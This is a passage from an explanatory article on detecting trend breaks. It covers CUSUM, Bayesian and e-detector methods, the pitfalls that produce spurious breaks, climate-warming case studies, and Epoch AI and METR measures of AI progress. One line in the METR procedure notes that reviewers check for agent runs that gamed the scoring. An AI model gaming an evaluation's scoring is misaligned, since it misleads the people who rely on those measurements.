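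The oldest is Walter Shewhart's control chart, on which a factory inspector plots each measurement and reacts if one falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard deviations from the target. As Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, point out, each decision ignores all earlier measurements, so small lasting changes can go unnoticed for a long time. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding the measurements up instead. His rule, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, is:

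S = max(0, previous S + z − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h

The value z is how far the latest result lies above the forecast, in standard deviations. The allowance k makes S fall when results are ordinary, and the maximum stops S from going below zero, so a long quiet period cannot hide a later rise. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a run of seven results gives:

| Result | z | Previous S + z − 0.5 | S |
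|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 4.1 (alarm) |

No single result reaches two standard deviations, so a Shewhart chart would give no alarm. A simulation in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* shows the same contrast. The average of a series with a standard deviation of 5 rises from 50 to about 56.5 at the eighth value. No point crosses the Shewhart limits, but a CUSUM with h = 5 reaches S = 4.98 at the eleventh value and gives an alarm at the twelfth.

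The allowance k should be half the size of the shift the analyst wants to catch, because S is then proportional to the logarithm of a running likelihood ratio. If the noise is normal and a change would raise the average z from 0 to δ, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for one result is δ × (z − δ/2). For a shift of one standard deviation, this is z − 0.5, which is what the CUSUM adds at each step. An S of 4.1 therefore means that the results since the third are e^4.1, or about 60, times as probable under the shift as without it. This ratio overstates the evidence because the rule picks the starting point most favourable to a shift.

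### False alarms and delay

Two numbers describe how well a detector performs. The average run length is the average number of observations before a false alarm in a series where nothing has changed. The detection delay is the average number of observations between a real shift and the alarm. The documentation of SAS, a statistics program, tabulates both for the one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5.

| h | Average run length | Delay, shift of 0.5 | Delay, shift of 1 | Delay, shift of 2 |
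|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 118 | 17.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 335 | 26.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 51.3 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

The shifts are in standard deviations. Each extra point on h makes false alarms nearly three times rarer but adds only two observations to the delay for a one-standard-deviation shift. Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, proved the general law behind this pattern in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971). According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, much of his early work on the subject came out of collaborations with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. For a detector with a long average run length, the shortest achievable delay is approximately:

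delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

D is the average evidence per observation after the change, measured as the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio, in units called nats. A likelihood ratio of ten is about 2.3 nats. The delay is the worst case over every possible date of the change and every possible history before it. Lorden showed that Page's rule reaches this limit as false alarms become rare, and George Moustakides later proved that, for any average run length, no rule has a shorter worst-case delay.

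*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the theory to spotting where a language model starts making things up. In its explanation of the formula, a detector must collect ln(average run length) nats before it stops, and each observation provides D nats. Each token (a word or piece of a word) provides about 3.5 nats in that application, so a detector could in principle react within a token or two. For normal noise and a shift of δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2, so a model release that shifts the average by one standard deviation provides only half a nat.

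Because D depends on the square of δ, halving the shift makes the delay four times as long under the formula. The formula leaves out a constant, so it is only rough at moderate run lengths. With h = 4, halving the shift raises the published delay 3.2 times, from 8.4 to 26.7 observations. Part of that increase comes from a poorly chosen k. When the average z and the allowance are both 0.5, S has no upward tendency and reaches the threshold only by chance. Using k = 0.25 and h = 8 instead of k = 0.5 and h = 5 cuts the delay for the smaller shift from 38.0 to 28.8 observations, but false alarms then come every 737 observations on average instead of every 931.

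### What the delays mean in years

For a factory that takes a measurement every minute, 27 observations are no hardship. Major AI models come out much less often. If the series gets four new values a year, or ten, the published figures become:

| | h = 4, four a year | h = 4, ten a year | h = 2, four a year | h = 2, ten a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to a false alarm | 84 years | 34 years | 10 years | 4 years |
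| Delay, shift of 2 | 10 months | 4 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| Delay, shift of 1 | 2.1 years | 10 months | 13 months | 5 months |
| Delay, shift of 0.5 | 6.7 years | 2.7 years | 2.5 years | 1 year |

Anyone tracking AI can tolerate false alarms far more often than once every 84 years, and limiting them to that rate means waiting two years to detect a shift. Using h = 2 roughly halves the wait, but with ten releases a year it raises the yearly chance of a false alarm from 3% at h = 4 to about 23%.

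A forecaster can use these chances to compute a likelihood ratio. Suppose ten models come out in a year, and a one-standard-deviation shift either happened just before the first of them or did not happen. With h = 4, the chance of an alarm during the year is more than one half if the shift happened and about 3% if it did not, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of at least 17. This is strong evidence of a shift in the series if the noise behaves as the rule assumes.

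Very small shifts take too long to detect. Veeravalli and Banerjee give the example of a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which can't be seen on a chart of the data. An optimal detector needs about 500 observations to find it, which would take 50 years at ten releases a year.

### A probability instead of an alarm

A CUSUM gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas a forecaster usually wants a probability. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate one by keeping track of the "run length", the time since the last change point. (This has nothing to do with the average run length of a detector.) Each possible run length has a probability, and each new observation leads to three steps:

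1. For every run length, calculate how probable the new observation was, given the data since that run began, and multiply by the probability of that run length.
2. Divide each result between two outcomes. With probability 1 − H the run continues and becomes one observation longer, and with probability H a change point occurs and the run length returns to zero.
3. Divide everything by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

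H is the hazard rate for change points in the data, not for transformative AI. If H is constant at 1/λ, the analyst expects a change about once every λ observations.

Suppose the forecasts have been accurate for a long time, so z has averaged zero, and then three results in a row are two standard deviations high. The analyst expects a change every 20 releases and thinks the new average could be anywhere within a few standard deviations of the old one. The probability that the old regime still holds is then 90% after the first high result, 57% after the second and 18% after the third. If the analyst expects a change only every 100 releases, the probability after the third is still 54%. The analyst's assumption about how often changes happen therefore determines whether these three results make a change more likely than not.

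Adams and MacKay tested the method on measurements from drilling a well, daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and dates of British coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the most likely run length fell to zero at the same points where the rock changed abruptly. With thousands of measurements from the well, a poor choice of H would soon have stopped mattering, but a list of AI models is too short for its effect to fade.

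Veeravalli and Banerjee give a formula for how much the prior assumption matters. If a change has a constant chance ρ of occurring at each step, and the analyst will accept a probability α that the alarm is false, the average delay of the best Bayesian detector is approximately:

delay ≈ |ln α| / (|ln(1 − ρ)| + D)

The first term in the denominator comes from the prior and the second from the data. With ρ = 5% and a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, the prior contributes 0.051 nats per release and the data only 0.005, so the detector would signal a change mainly because enough time had passed.

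Adams and MacKay's method assumes that observations between two change points are independent and come from the same distribution. A steadily growing series violates this assumption, so the analyst has to apply the method to the forecast errors or to the gains from one model to the next.

### Detectors with weaker assumptions

Both CUSUM tables and Bayesian probabilities rely on a model of the noise. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) remove most of that reliance. An e-detector is a running score M that is never negative. If nothing has changed, then whatever rule you use to decide when to stop, the expected value of M when you stop is at most the expected number of observations by then. Raising an alarm when M reaches 1/α guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α, because M is at least 1/α at the alarm and its expected value there cannot exceed the expected waiting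 time.

They build such scores out of bets. Before each release, an imaginary gambler adds one dollar to the pot and stakes it on the series having changed, at odds that do not favour the gambler if it hasn't. The pot after each release is:

M = L × (previous M + 1)

L is the payoff per dollar bet. Suppose that, if nothing has changed, each new model has at most an even chance of beating the trend line, whatever happened before. Then L can be 1.50 dollars if the model beats the line and 0.50 if it doesn't. If one dollar is added to the pot before each release and every model beats the line, the pot grows to 1.5, 3.8, 7.1, 12.2, 19.8, 31.2 and then 48.3 dollars. An alarm set at 40 dollars would go off at the seventh release. If nothing has changed, the average wait for a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least 40 releases.

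The guarantee requires only the statement about even chances, not a normal distribution, constant variance or independence. But detection is slower. After a one-standard-deviation shift in normal noise, a model beats the old line 84% of the time, and the leading term in Shin and colleagues' upper bound on the delay is 16 releases. A CUSUM with a similar average run length takes 4.5 releases if its assumptions hold.

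An analyst can also set a CUSUM threshold without a tighter model of the noise. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) cites Lorden's proof that a threshold of h on the log-likelihood scale gives an average run length of at least e^h. For h = 4 this guarantees 55 observations, while the published value is 335, so a threshold set from the bound is safe but higher than necessary. This method still requires the analyst to know the distributions before and after the change, whereas e-detectors do not.

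Shin and colleagues tested their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' points margin in each basketball game from 2010 to 2018. They defined the old state as an average margin of −1 or worse and the new state as one above +1, and assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points. They set the average run length, the expected time to a false alarm if nothing changes, to at least 1,000 games, or more than ten regular seasons. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team. The Cavaliers play 82 regular-season games a year, far more than the number of major models any AI developer releases.

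### Level jumps and slope changes

All these detectors can signal that something changed, but the consequences depend on what changed. A level jump is a one-off step up, after which the series grows at its old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in how fast it grows. In regression they need different terms:

- Level jump: y = a + b·t + d·(1 if t > τ, otherwise 0)
- Slope change: y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

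Suppose six successive models score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the next two score 9 and 10. A level jump of 2 after the sixth model fits these scores perfectly. If the analyst keeps the old line for the first six models and allows only a slope change, the best fit has a slope of 2.2 after the sixth model and misses the last two scores by 0.8 and 0.4. With ordinary measurement noise, an analyst could not tell which fit is right. The level jump implies that the series reaches 30 at model 28, two models earlier than on the old trend, while the slope change implies that it gets there at about model 17. An analyst who fits only a slope change will report that progress has more than doubled in speed, even if the only real change was a one-time jump.

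Only later data can distinguish a rise in slope from a one-time jump. If the slope rises by c per release, the series is c above its old line after one release, 2c after two, and so on. After m releases, the sum of squared differences between this series and the best-fitting jump is c²·m(m² − 1)/12. Dividing that sum by twice the noise variance gives the expected evidence for a slope change over a jump, in nats. If the slope rises by a quarter of the noise's standard deviation per release, reaching a likelihood ratio of ten takes about ten releases after the break, which is two and a half years at four releases a year or one year at ten. If it rises by half a standard deviation, it takes six or seven releases. Both figures assume the analyst knows the old line exactly, so real series need more releases.

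A live detector also has difficulty telling a lasting slope change from a one-time jump in level. If z measures the distance from the old trend line, a lasting slope change pushes z up further with each release. When z rises by a tenth of a standard deviation per release, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 would raise an alarm at the 14th release if there were no noise. But a level jump of one standard deviation also triggers an alarm, after about eight releases, even though growth returned to normal immediately after the jump. The published delays apply to level jumps. Delays for a steady drift need a separate calculation, which Knoth's software package *Statistical Process Control* (2024) provides.

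The analyst can instead let z measure the gain from one model to the next. A level jump then produces one large value. A jump of three standard deviations raises S by 2.5, below the threshold of 4, and S returns to zero over the next five ordinary releases. A slope change raises every later gain by the same amount, so S keeps climbing if the shift is larger than k. But each gain is small compared with its noise, so detection can be slow. If the extra growth per release is half a standard deviation of the gains, the delay is 27 releases, or almost seven years at four releases a year.

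## Why noise is mistaken for a trend break

A 5% test gives a false alarm one time in twenty only if its assumptions hold. When they fail, the real rate can be several times higher, and a significant break is weaker evidence than it appears. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a significant result is with a real change than without one, cannot exceed one divided by the false-alarm rate. That limit is 20 at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 2.5 at 40%. At 40%, even a test that never missed a real change could raise the probability of one from 20% to only 38%.

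### Searching for the best date

If only one coefficient, such as the slope, can change, the 5% threshold for a date fixed in advance is 3.84. Andrews gives a corrected threshold of 8.68 for a search over the middle 70% of the series and 9.71 for a search over the middle 90%. An analyst who searches the middle 70% of a long series but keeps the 3.84 threshold will report a break about 40% of the time when nothing has changed. The rate is lower for a series of 20 models, which has fewer dates to try, but still far above 5%.

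Besides the break date, the analyst usually also chooses where the series starts, what shape the trend can take and which other influences to include. No published threshold accounts for choices that she doesn't report. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, moved the start of his temperature series between 1955 and 1980, which changed which data sets showed a significant acceleration. Reschenhofer (2026), in *Remarks on the acceleration of global warming*, warns that a barely significant result from a model with many adjustable parts may come from data snooping, trying options on the same data until one works.

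### Noise with a memory

AI results probably violate the assumption of independent noise, because developers build each model on the last. If one model is above the trend, its successors are likely to be above it too. Statisticians call this serial correlation, and it produces runs of high values that look like a trend break.

Suppose an analyst compares the averages before and after a fixed date in a long series, using a 5% test that assumes independent noise. If the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.3, the test will give a false alarm about 15% of the time. The rate rises to 26% at a correlation of 0.5 and 51% at 0.8.

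The extreme case is a random walk, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step, so the effect of a lucky step carries into every later value. Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995), in *Spurious Break*, showed that the usual method can estimate a break near the middle of such a series even when it has none. Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996), in *Spurious number of breaks*, then found that BIC selects too many breaks in a random walk. They treated BIC as a stand-in for what a person would infer from looking at the graph, so people probably make the same mistake by eye.

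Noise can also change in size or character partway through a series. In *Testing parameter stability*, O'Reilly and Whelan found that searches for a break at an unknown date report breaks too often when the variance changes, as they do when the series is strongly persistent. Sometimes the noise changes because the measuring instrument does. Reschenhofer discarded the first 30 years of a global temperature record because the month-to-month correlation in its year-on-year changes was about 0.25 before 1880 and 0.65 afterwards, a difference too large to be due to chance. A new version of an AI benchmark, or a new way of running it, could produce a similar shift without any change in the models.

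### Smooth curves

A break test can correctly detect that growth is not constant but wrongly indicate that something happened on a particular date. Vera-Valdés proved that if a series curves upwards smoothly, a break test will, given enough data, reject the straight line and pick a break date even though no break occurred.

The break date chosen by fitting a single bend can depend on where the data end. If the growth rate rises by the same amount each year, the best-fitting bend falls at the midpoint of the series. With data from 2016 to 2024 the break would appear in 2020, and with data to 2028 it would appear in 2022. A break date that keeps moving later as data accumulate is therefore a sign of a smooth curve. In that case progress really is speeding up, but there is no reason to look for a cause specific to 2020.

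### Many series and many looks

An analyst who tests 20 independent series at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, because the chance of none is 0.95^20, or 36%. AI benchmarks are not independent, since most of them test the same models. This makes a false alarm somewhere less likely, but false alarms tend to occur together. One model that happens to suit the style of several tests can produce an apparent trend break in all of them at once, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

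Retesting one series after every release has a similar effect, though a smaller one because successive tests share most of their data. Suppose an analyst repeatedly tests whether the average of a growing set of pure noise differs from zero, each time at the 5% level. The chance of at least one significant result is 19% after 10 equally spaced tests, 25% after 20, and 37% after 100.

### Charts that keep only the record-holders

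Many charts of AI progress show only models that beat every earlier one. This selection keeps lucky results for good and discards unlucky ones.

Suppose the models' true ability rises by one point per release. The first five models score 1 to 5, the sixth is lucky and scores 9 instead of 6, and the next five score 7 to 11. The seventh, eighth and ninth models set no record, so they do not appear on a chart of record scores. The record rises by four points at the sixth model, by only one point in total over the next four releases, and then by one point per release. An analyst who looks at the chart from the sixth model onwards will conclude that progress became four times as fast at the tenth.

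Records also depend on how many models developers release. If scores vary around a trend with a normal distribution, the best of five models is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the trend, while the best of 20 is 1.87 above it. Going from five releases a year to 20 would therefore lift the record by about 0.7 standard deviations, even if the average model improved no faster. In a short series, this jump in level is easy to mistake for a change in slope.

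### Real changes that tests miss

A test can also fail to detect a change that did happen. Its power is the chance that it detects a change of a given size, and in short series the power is low. Suppose the slope doubles halfway through the series, the analyst knows the date, and the typical scatter around the trend equals three releases' worth of progress at the old rate. The chance of a significant result at the 5% level is then:

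| Releases in the series | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 15 | 25% |
| 20 | 52% |
| 30 | 97% |

If the analyst has to search for the date, the higher threshold cuts the figure for 20 releases to roughly 25%.

Finding no significant break is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. With ten releases, the chance of finding none is 90% if the slope doubled and 95% if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.95, which lowers a 20% belief in a doubling to 19%. Finding no break in the search over 20 releases lowers it only to about 17%.

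Low power also means that analysts who report only significant breaks will, on average, exaggerate their size. In the 20-release example, the true slope ratio is 2, but a bend midway through the series passes the search threshold only if the estimated ratio is at least about 2.4.

### The supposed pause in global warming

Climate scientists have argued over trend breaks for more than a decade, with better data than anyone has on AI. They have monthly global temperature records going back to the nineteenth century, several teams that process them separately, and a good understanding of the main sources of noise.

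The first dispute was about whether global warming slowed after 1998. Risbey (2018) reported that more than two hundred climate articles had discussed this "pause" or "hiatus". The slowdown looked large in HadCRUT4, the British temperature record, where warming was 0.17°C per decade from 1972 to 2000 and 0.03°C per decade from 2001 to 2014.

Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, calculated how often such a slow stretch would appear if nothing had changed:

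1. They measured the slope and scatter of the temperatures from 1972 to 2000.
2. They generated 10,000 artificial series of 43 years, all with that slope throughout and random noise of the same size.
3. They counted the series that contained at least one 14-year stretch with warming as slow as the real figure for 2001 to 2014.

| Record | Warming per decade, 1972–2000 | Warming per decade, 2001–2014 | Chance for one random 14-year period | Chance somewhere in the series |
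|---|---|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT4 | 0.172°C | 0.030°C | under 2% | 31% |
| GISTEMP (NASA) | 0.173°C | 0.074°C | under 10% | 73% |

The chance that a randomly chosen period would warm so slowly is the wrong one to use, because people picked out 2001 to 2014 for its slow warming. Rahmstorf and colleagues compare this mistake to rolling two dice until both show a one and then announcing that the dice are loaded. For a slightly different period, 2000 to 2012, 96% of the simulated series had a stretch as slow as the one in NASA's record, so a record without such a stretch would have been surprising.

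Rahmstorf and colleagues also found that some analysts had fitted two separate lines and compared only the slopes. The lines could start at different heights, so the model had an extra coefficient that the comparison ignored. When Rahmstorf's team counted both coefficients, the p-value (the chance of a result at least that extreme if nothing had changed) was 6.4% for the HadCRUT4 break and 29.5% for the break in the American NOAA record. Neither figure accounts for the choice of break date. When the team made the lines meet, no record showed a change with even 80% confidence.

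The same paper also rejected the opposite claim, that warming had accelerated. Journalists were asking about this as 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a new heat record in most data sets, but Rahmstorf and colleagues found no change point after 1980 in any of five data sets.

### The search for a recent surge

After 2023 became the hottest year yet measured, people again asked whether the warming rate had changed. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, fitted joined lines to four temperature records and found only one change point, around 1970. In the HadCRUT series from 1970 to 2023, the most likely date for a further change was 2012, with warming of 0.19°C per decade before it and 0.29°C after, an increase of 53%.

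The test statistic for that change was 1.53, below the 2.01 needed even if the date had been fixed in advance. Searching for the date raised the threshold to 3.11, based on 100,000 simulated series with a constant trend. With data to 2023, the test could have detected a change in 2012 only if warming afterward had reached about 0.39°C per decade, more than double the earlier rate.

The minimum detectable change depends heavily on how many years of data follow the change point. For a change in 2015 and data to 2024, the warming rate would have to rise by 133% to be detected. For a change in 2012 and data to 2040, a 40% rise would be enough. Because the test had so little power, Beaulieu and colleagues were right to say that the record was too short to tell, rather than conclude that warming had stayed constant.

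They also showed how easily a wrong assumption creates breaks. When they treated the yearly errors as independent and let the lines jump, the method produced a new regime in the 1970s, another in 2000 and an acceleration in 2012. A test of the errors rejected the independence assumption with a p-value below 0.00001.

### Removing known influences

One way to gain statistical power without waiting for more data is to reduce the noise. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (March 2026), Foster and Rahmstorf first repeated the 2024 test with one more year of data, and the result still fell short of 95% confidence. They then estimated and subtracted the effects of El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific), volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output on each month's temperature. Independent measurements exist for all three.

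In the adjusted data, all five temperature records showed acceleration with more than 98% confidence. The change-point model put the start in 2013 or 2014 and the current rate at 0.34 to 0.42°C per decade, compared with just under 0.2°C before. If that date is right, the 2017 paper, which Foster and Rahmstorf also co-wrote, tested for an acceleration only two or three years after one had begun. Its method was sound, but it had almost no chance of detecting the change that early. Even with the adjustment, only two of the five records still passed the 95% level when Foster and Rahmstorf left out 2023 and 2024.

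The main objection to the adjustment is that it is itself an estimate. Nathan Lenssen, a climate scientist at the Colorado School of Mines, agreed in *How robust is our accelerometer?* (2026) that the methods were generally sound, but pointed out that the tests treat the adjusted temperatures as exact. Robert Lund, a co-author of the 2024 study, made the same objection in Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* and said there was still no statistical evidence of a sudden acceleration. Foster and Rahmstorf accept that their method may not have removed all of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024.

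Vera-Valdés partly answers this objection. He put El Niño and solar activity into the same regression as the trend, so the test accounted for uncertainty about their effects. In a single test on data from 1970 to 2025, the acceleration was significant in all five records. But climate scientists had been testing for acceleration for years as the data came in. He therefore also repeated the test for each of the 432 final months from 1990 onwards, and raised the threshold for significance to allow for the repetition.

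| Record | Acceleration significant from, uncorrected | First significant, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GISTEMP | March 2016 | September 2023 |
| NOAA | May 2017 | July 2023 |
| ERA5 | December 2017 | July 2024 |
| HadCRUT | December 2019 | never |
| Berkeley Earth | July 2023 | never |

None of the 2,160 corrected tests was significant without the adjustment for El Niño and solar activity, so the result depends on that adjustment. It also depends on which team's temperature record the analyst uses.

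Analysts disagree more about the size of the acceleration in global warming than about its existence. Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés (2026), in *The kinematics of global warming*, applied four methods to the same five records, with data to the summer of 2026. The methods gave very similar estimates of total warming, about 1.42°C above pre-industrial levels, but their average estimates of the current warming rate were 0.28, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.50°C per decade. The lowest came from a model in which the rate rises steadily over the whole period, and the highest from a method that follows recent data closely.

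Warming now looks more likely than not to have accelerated in the past decade. Making that case took about ten years of monthly data and separate measurements of the biggest source of noise. The yearly scatter in temperature is about as large as five years of warming, so a change may be detectable with fewer observations in AI measures that rise faster relative to their noise. But AI researchers have no long, independent record of the things that push scores up and down, such as how much computing power each developer used on the test.

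### Simulating the case of no change

Simulated thresholds are safer than published ones for short series, provided the simulation uses realistic noise and repeats every step of the analyst's procedure, including any model selection and the search for a break date. Diebold and Chen (1996), in *Testing structural stability with endogenous breakpoint*, compared simulated and published thresholds for tests with an unknown break date. O'Reilly and Whelan's simulated thresholds brought the false-alarm rate close to the intended 5%. In Vera-Valdés's single test on the full temperature series, simulating noise with memory raised the threshold from 1.96 to between 2.5 and 2.6.

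The simulation is reliable only if its model of the noise is accurate, and the noise is hard to estimate from a short series. If neighbouring errors have a true correlation of 0.5, the usual estimate from 20 points around a fitted line averages only about 0.3. A test that corrects for 0.3 would still have a false-alarm rate of roughly 12%. For charts that show only record-setting models, the analyst also has to simulate all the models, including those that never appeared on the chart, and then keep only the records.

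### Fixing the test in advance

An analyst who names the series, the date, the type of change and the threshold before seeing the data can use the lower threshold for a single test. In Beaulieu and colleagues' example, the smallest detectable increase in warming would fall from 107% to about 70%. But the date has to come from a source other than the series. Beaulieu and colleagues suggest satellite measurements or climate simulations. For AI, the date might be the month when developers adopted a new training method.

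An analyst who names the date of a trend break in advance may guess wrong. If the real change came two years after that date, the test counts two years of old growth as new and loses power. Analysts have also usually seen the past data, or results based on them, before they run a test. Reschenhofer concedes that some data snooping is unavoidable for anyone who builds on earlier studies of virtually the same data. An analyst who has already seen the scores of 2025 and 2026 can run a clean test only on later models. She also can't validly decide to test only for rises after seeing one. Beaulieu and colleagues kept their test two-sided for this reason, although this reduced its power somewhat.

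### Predicting held-out data

Another way to guard against overfitting is to fit the trend to part of the series and predict the rest, as Epoch AI does with benchmark scores. Beaulieu and colleagues fitted their model to four temperature records up to 2022 and predicted 2023. The actual temperature was above the 99th percentile of the prediction in all four. Yet their test found no change in the warming rate, so a surprising value can come from an unusual year rather than a new trend.

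Held-out prediction is also slow. In the earlier example, where the scatter equals three releases' worth of progress, suppose the slope doubles just after the 20th model. The average miss from a trend line fitted to the first 20 models would not fall outside the line's 95% prediction interval until about the eighth new release. Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, but only if the noise is at most weakly correlated from one release to the next. An analyst who changes the trend model after seeing the held-out data has to wait for new releases to test it.

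### Correcting for repeated tests

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 series, each must pass at the 0.25% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, whether or not the series are independent. In the 20-release example with a known date, this reduces the chance of detecting a doubled slope from 52% to about 12%.

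Bonferroni's rule is stricter than necessary when tests overlap heavily. Vera-Valdés instead simulated all 432 tests together and set the threshold using the largest result from each simulation, which accounts for how similar the tests are. Even so, the correction delayed detection by six to seven and a half years in three records.

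## Trend breaks in AI benchmark scores

Scores on a single AI benchmark start near zero, rise quickly and then level off near 100%, even if models improve at a constant speed, so they are poorly suited to detecting a trend break. Analysts mostly use two longer series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete. Growth in both seems to have sped up in 2024.

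### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

The ECI adapts item response theory, a method for scoring exams. The theory gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from the record of right and wrong answers. Examiners can then compare students who answered different questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat AI models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions:

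score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

On a benchmark with α = 2 and D = 2, models whose capability starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.5 a year would score 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% in successive years. The yearly gain rises from 7 points to 23 and then falls back to 7, although capability rises at a constant rate.

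Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They used each benchmark's average score because results on individual questions are often unavailable. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α, so the scale needs a convention. The published ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models are 0.84 units apart in the 2025 paper, so one unit is about 24 ECI points. Shifting or stretching the scale does not affect a slope ratio.

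Frontier models, meaning those that set a record on release, gained about 0.55 units a year in that data, or 13 ECI points.

### How METR estimates time horizons

METR sets out its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates.
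2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results, with the same shape as the curve in the ECI.

The curve is:

chance of success = σ(β × (ln H − ln t))

Here t is the task's length, β is the steepness of the curve and H is the time horizon. When t equals H, the chance is 50%.

An agent's horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and an agent with a two-hour horizon can still fail at tasks that people finish in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

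Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises in a nearly straight line with the ECI score (R² = 0.85). A gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every four months. Because steady ECI gains correspond to exponential growth in the horizon, analysts look for trend breaks in the logarithm of the horizon.

### A test on artificial data

How soon would this kind of analysis catch a sudden acceleration? Nobody knows for certain when the real speed of progress changed, so Ho and colleagues made artificial data in which they did know:

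1. They made model capability rise steadily until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then two, four or eight times as fast. They scattered models around this line with random noise, 600 of them over ten years in one example.
2. They created 30 artificial benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty, tested each model on a random quarter of them and calculated the scores.
3. They estimated capabilities from the scores alone and fitted two joined lines to the frontier models, with the computer choosing the date of the bend. If the slope ratio exceeded a threshold, they counted an acceleration as detected.

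With moderate noise, a doubling of speed was detectable within two to three months when all models sped up. Larger accelerations took almost as long to detect. Noise mattered much more than the size of the acceleration. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

The procedure is quick partly because it raises many false alarms. On artificial data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. An alarm is therefore only weak evidence of an acceleration, and Ho and colleagues recommend the procedure only for flagging possible cases to examine more closely.

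These false-alarm rates are more realistic than those implied by a textbook threshold, because the simulation keeps only frontier models and searches for the break date, as analysts do with real data. But the simulation gives each model independent noise, and the noise in real series is probably not independent, so the true rates could be higher.

### The 2024 break

On the real scores, the same procedure found a change in slope in April 2024. Frontier progress rose from 0.352 units a year to 0.689, or from about 8 ECI points a year to 16. The ratio of the slopes was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2, so Ho and colleagues had not detected an acceleration by their own rule.

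Epoch AI repeated the exercise in December 2025 with 149 models, 17 of which had set a record. It tried 5,000 dates for the break, and 8 April 2024 fitted best. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. BIC favoured the break over a single straight line by a factor of 5.7, which would raise a 20% prior probability of a break to 59%. A heavier penalty that counts the break date as two coefficients would reduce the factor to about 1.4 and the resulting probability to 26%.

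Epoch AI then resampled the data with replacement 2,000 times and fitted the lines again each time. The line with a bend had a better BIC than the straight line in about 80% of the samples. The 90% interval for the slope ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1. The break date was even less certain, with an interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

The period before the break is the weak part of this analysis. Epoch's table has only six records from it, four of them from the fourteen weeks between December 2021 and March 2022. The record rose by about 17 points a year from DeepMind's Gopher to GPT-4, faster than after the break, but by less than one point in the year after GPT-4. The figure of 8.3 therefore averages a period of fast growth and a period of almost none. The early scores are also very uncertain: Gopher's could be anywhere from 82 to 110. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions change little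 without the models from before 2023, but the "before" period then consists mostly of the slow growth after GPT-4.

Growth in time horizons also appears to have sped up. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration from October 2024. METR's researchers had suggested that the doubling time fell from seven months to four during 2024, a slope ratio of 1.75. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. All three estimates come from the same METR measurements, so their agreement adds little evidence.

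### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, contains a more careful test, based on prediction. It covers four measures:

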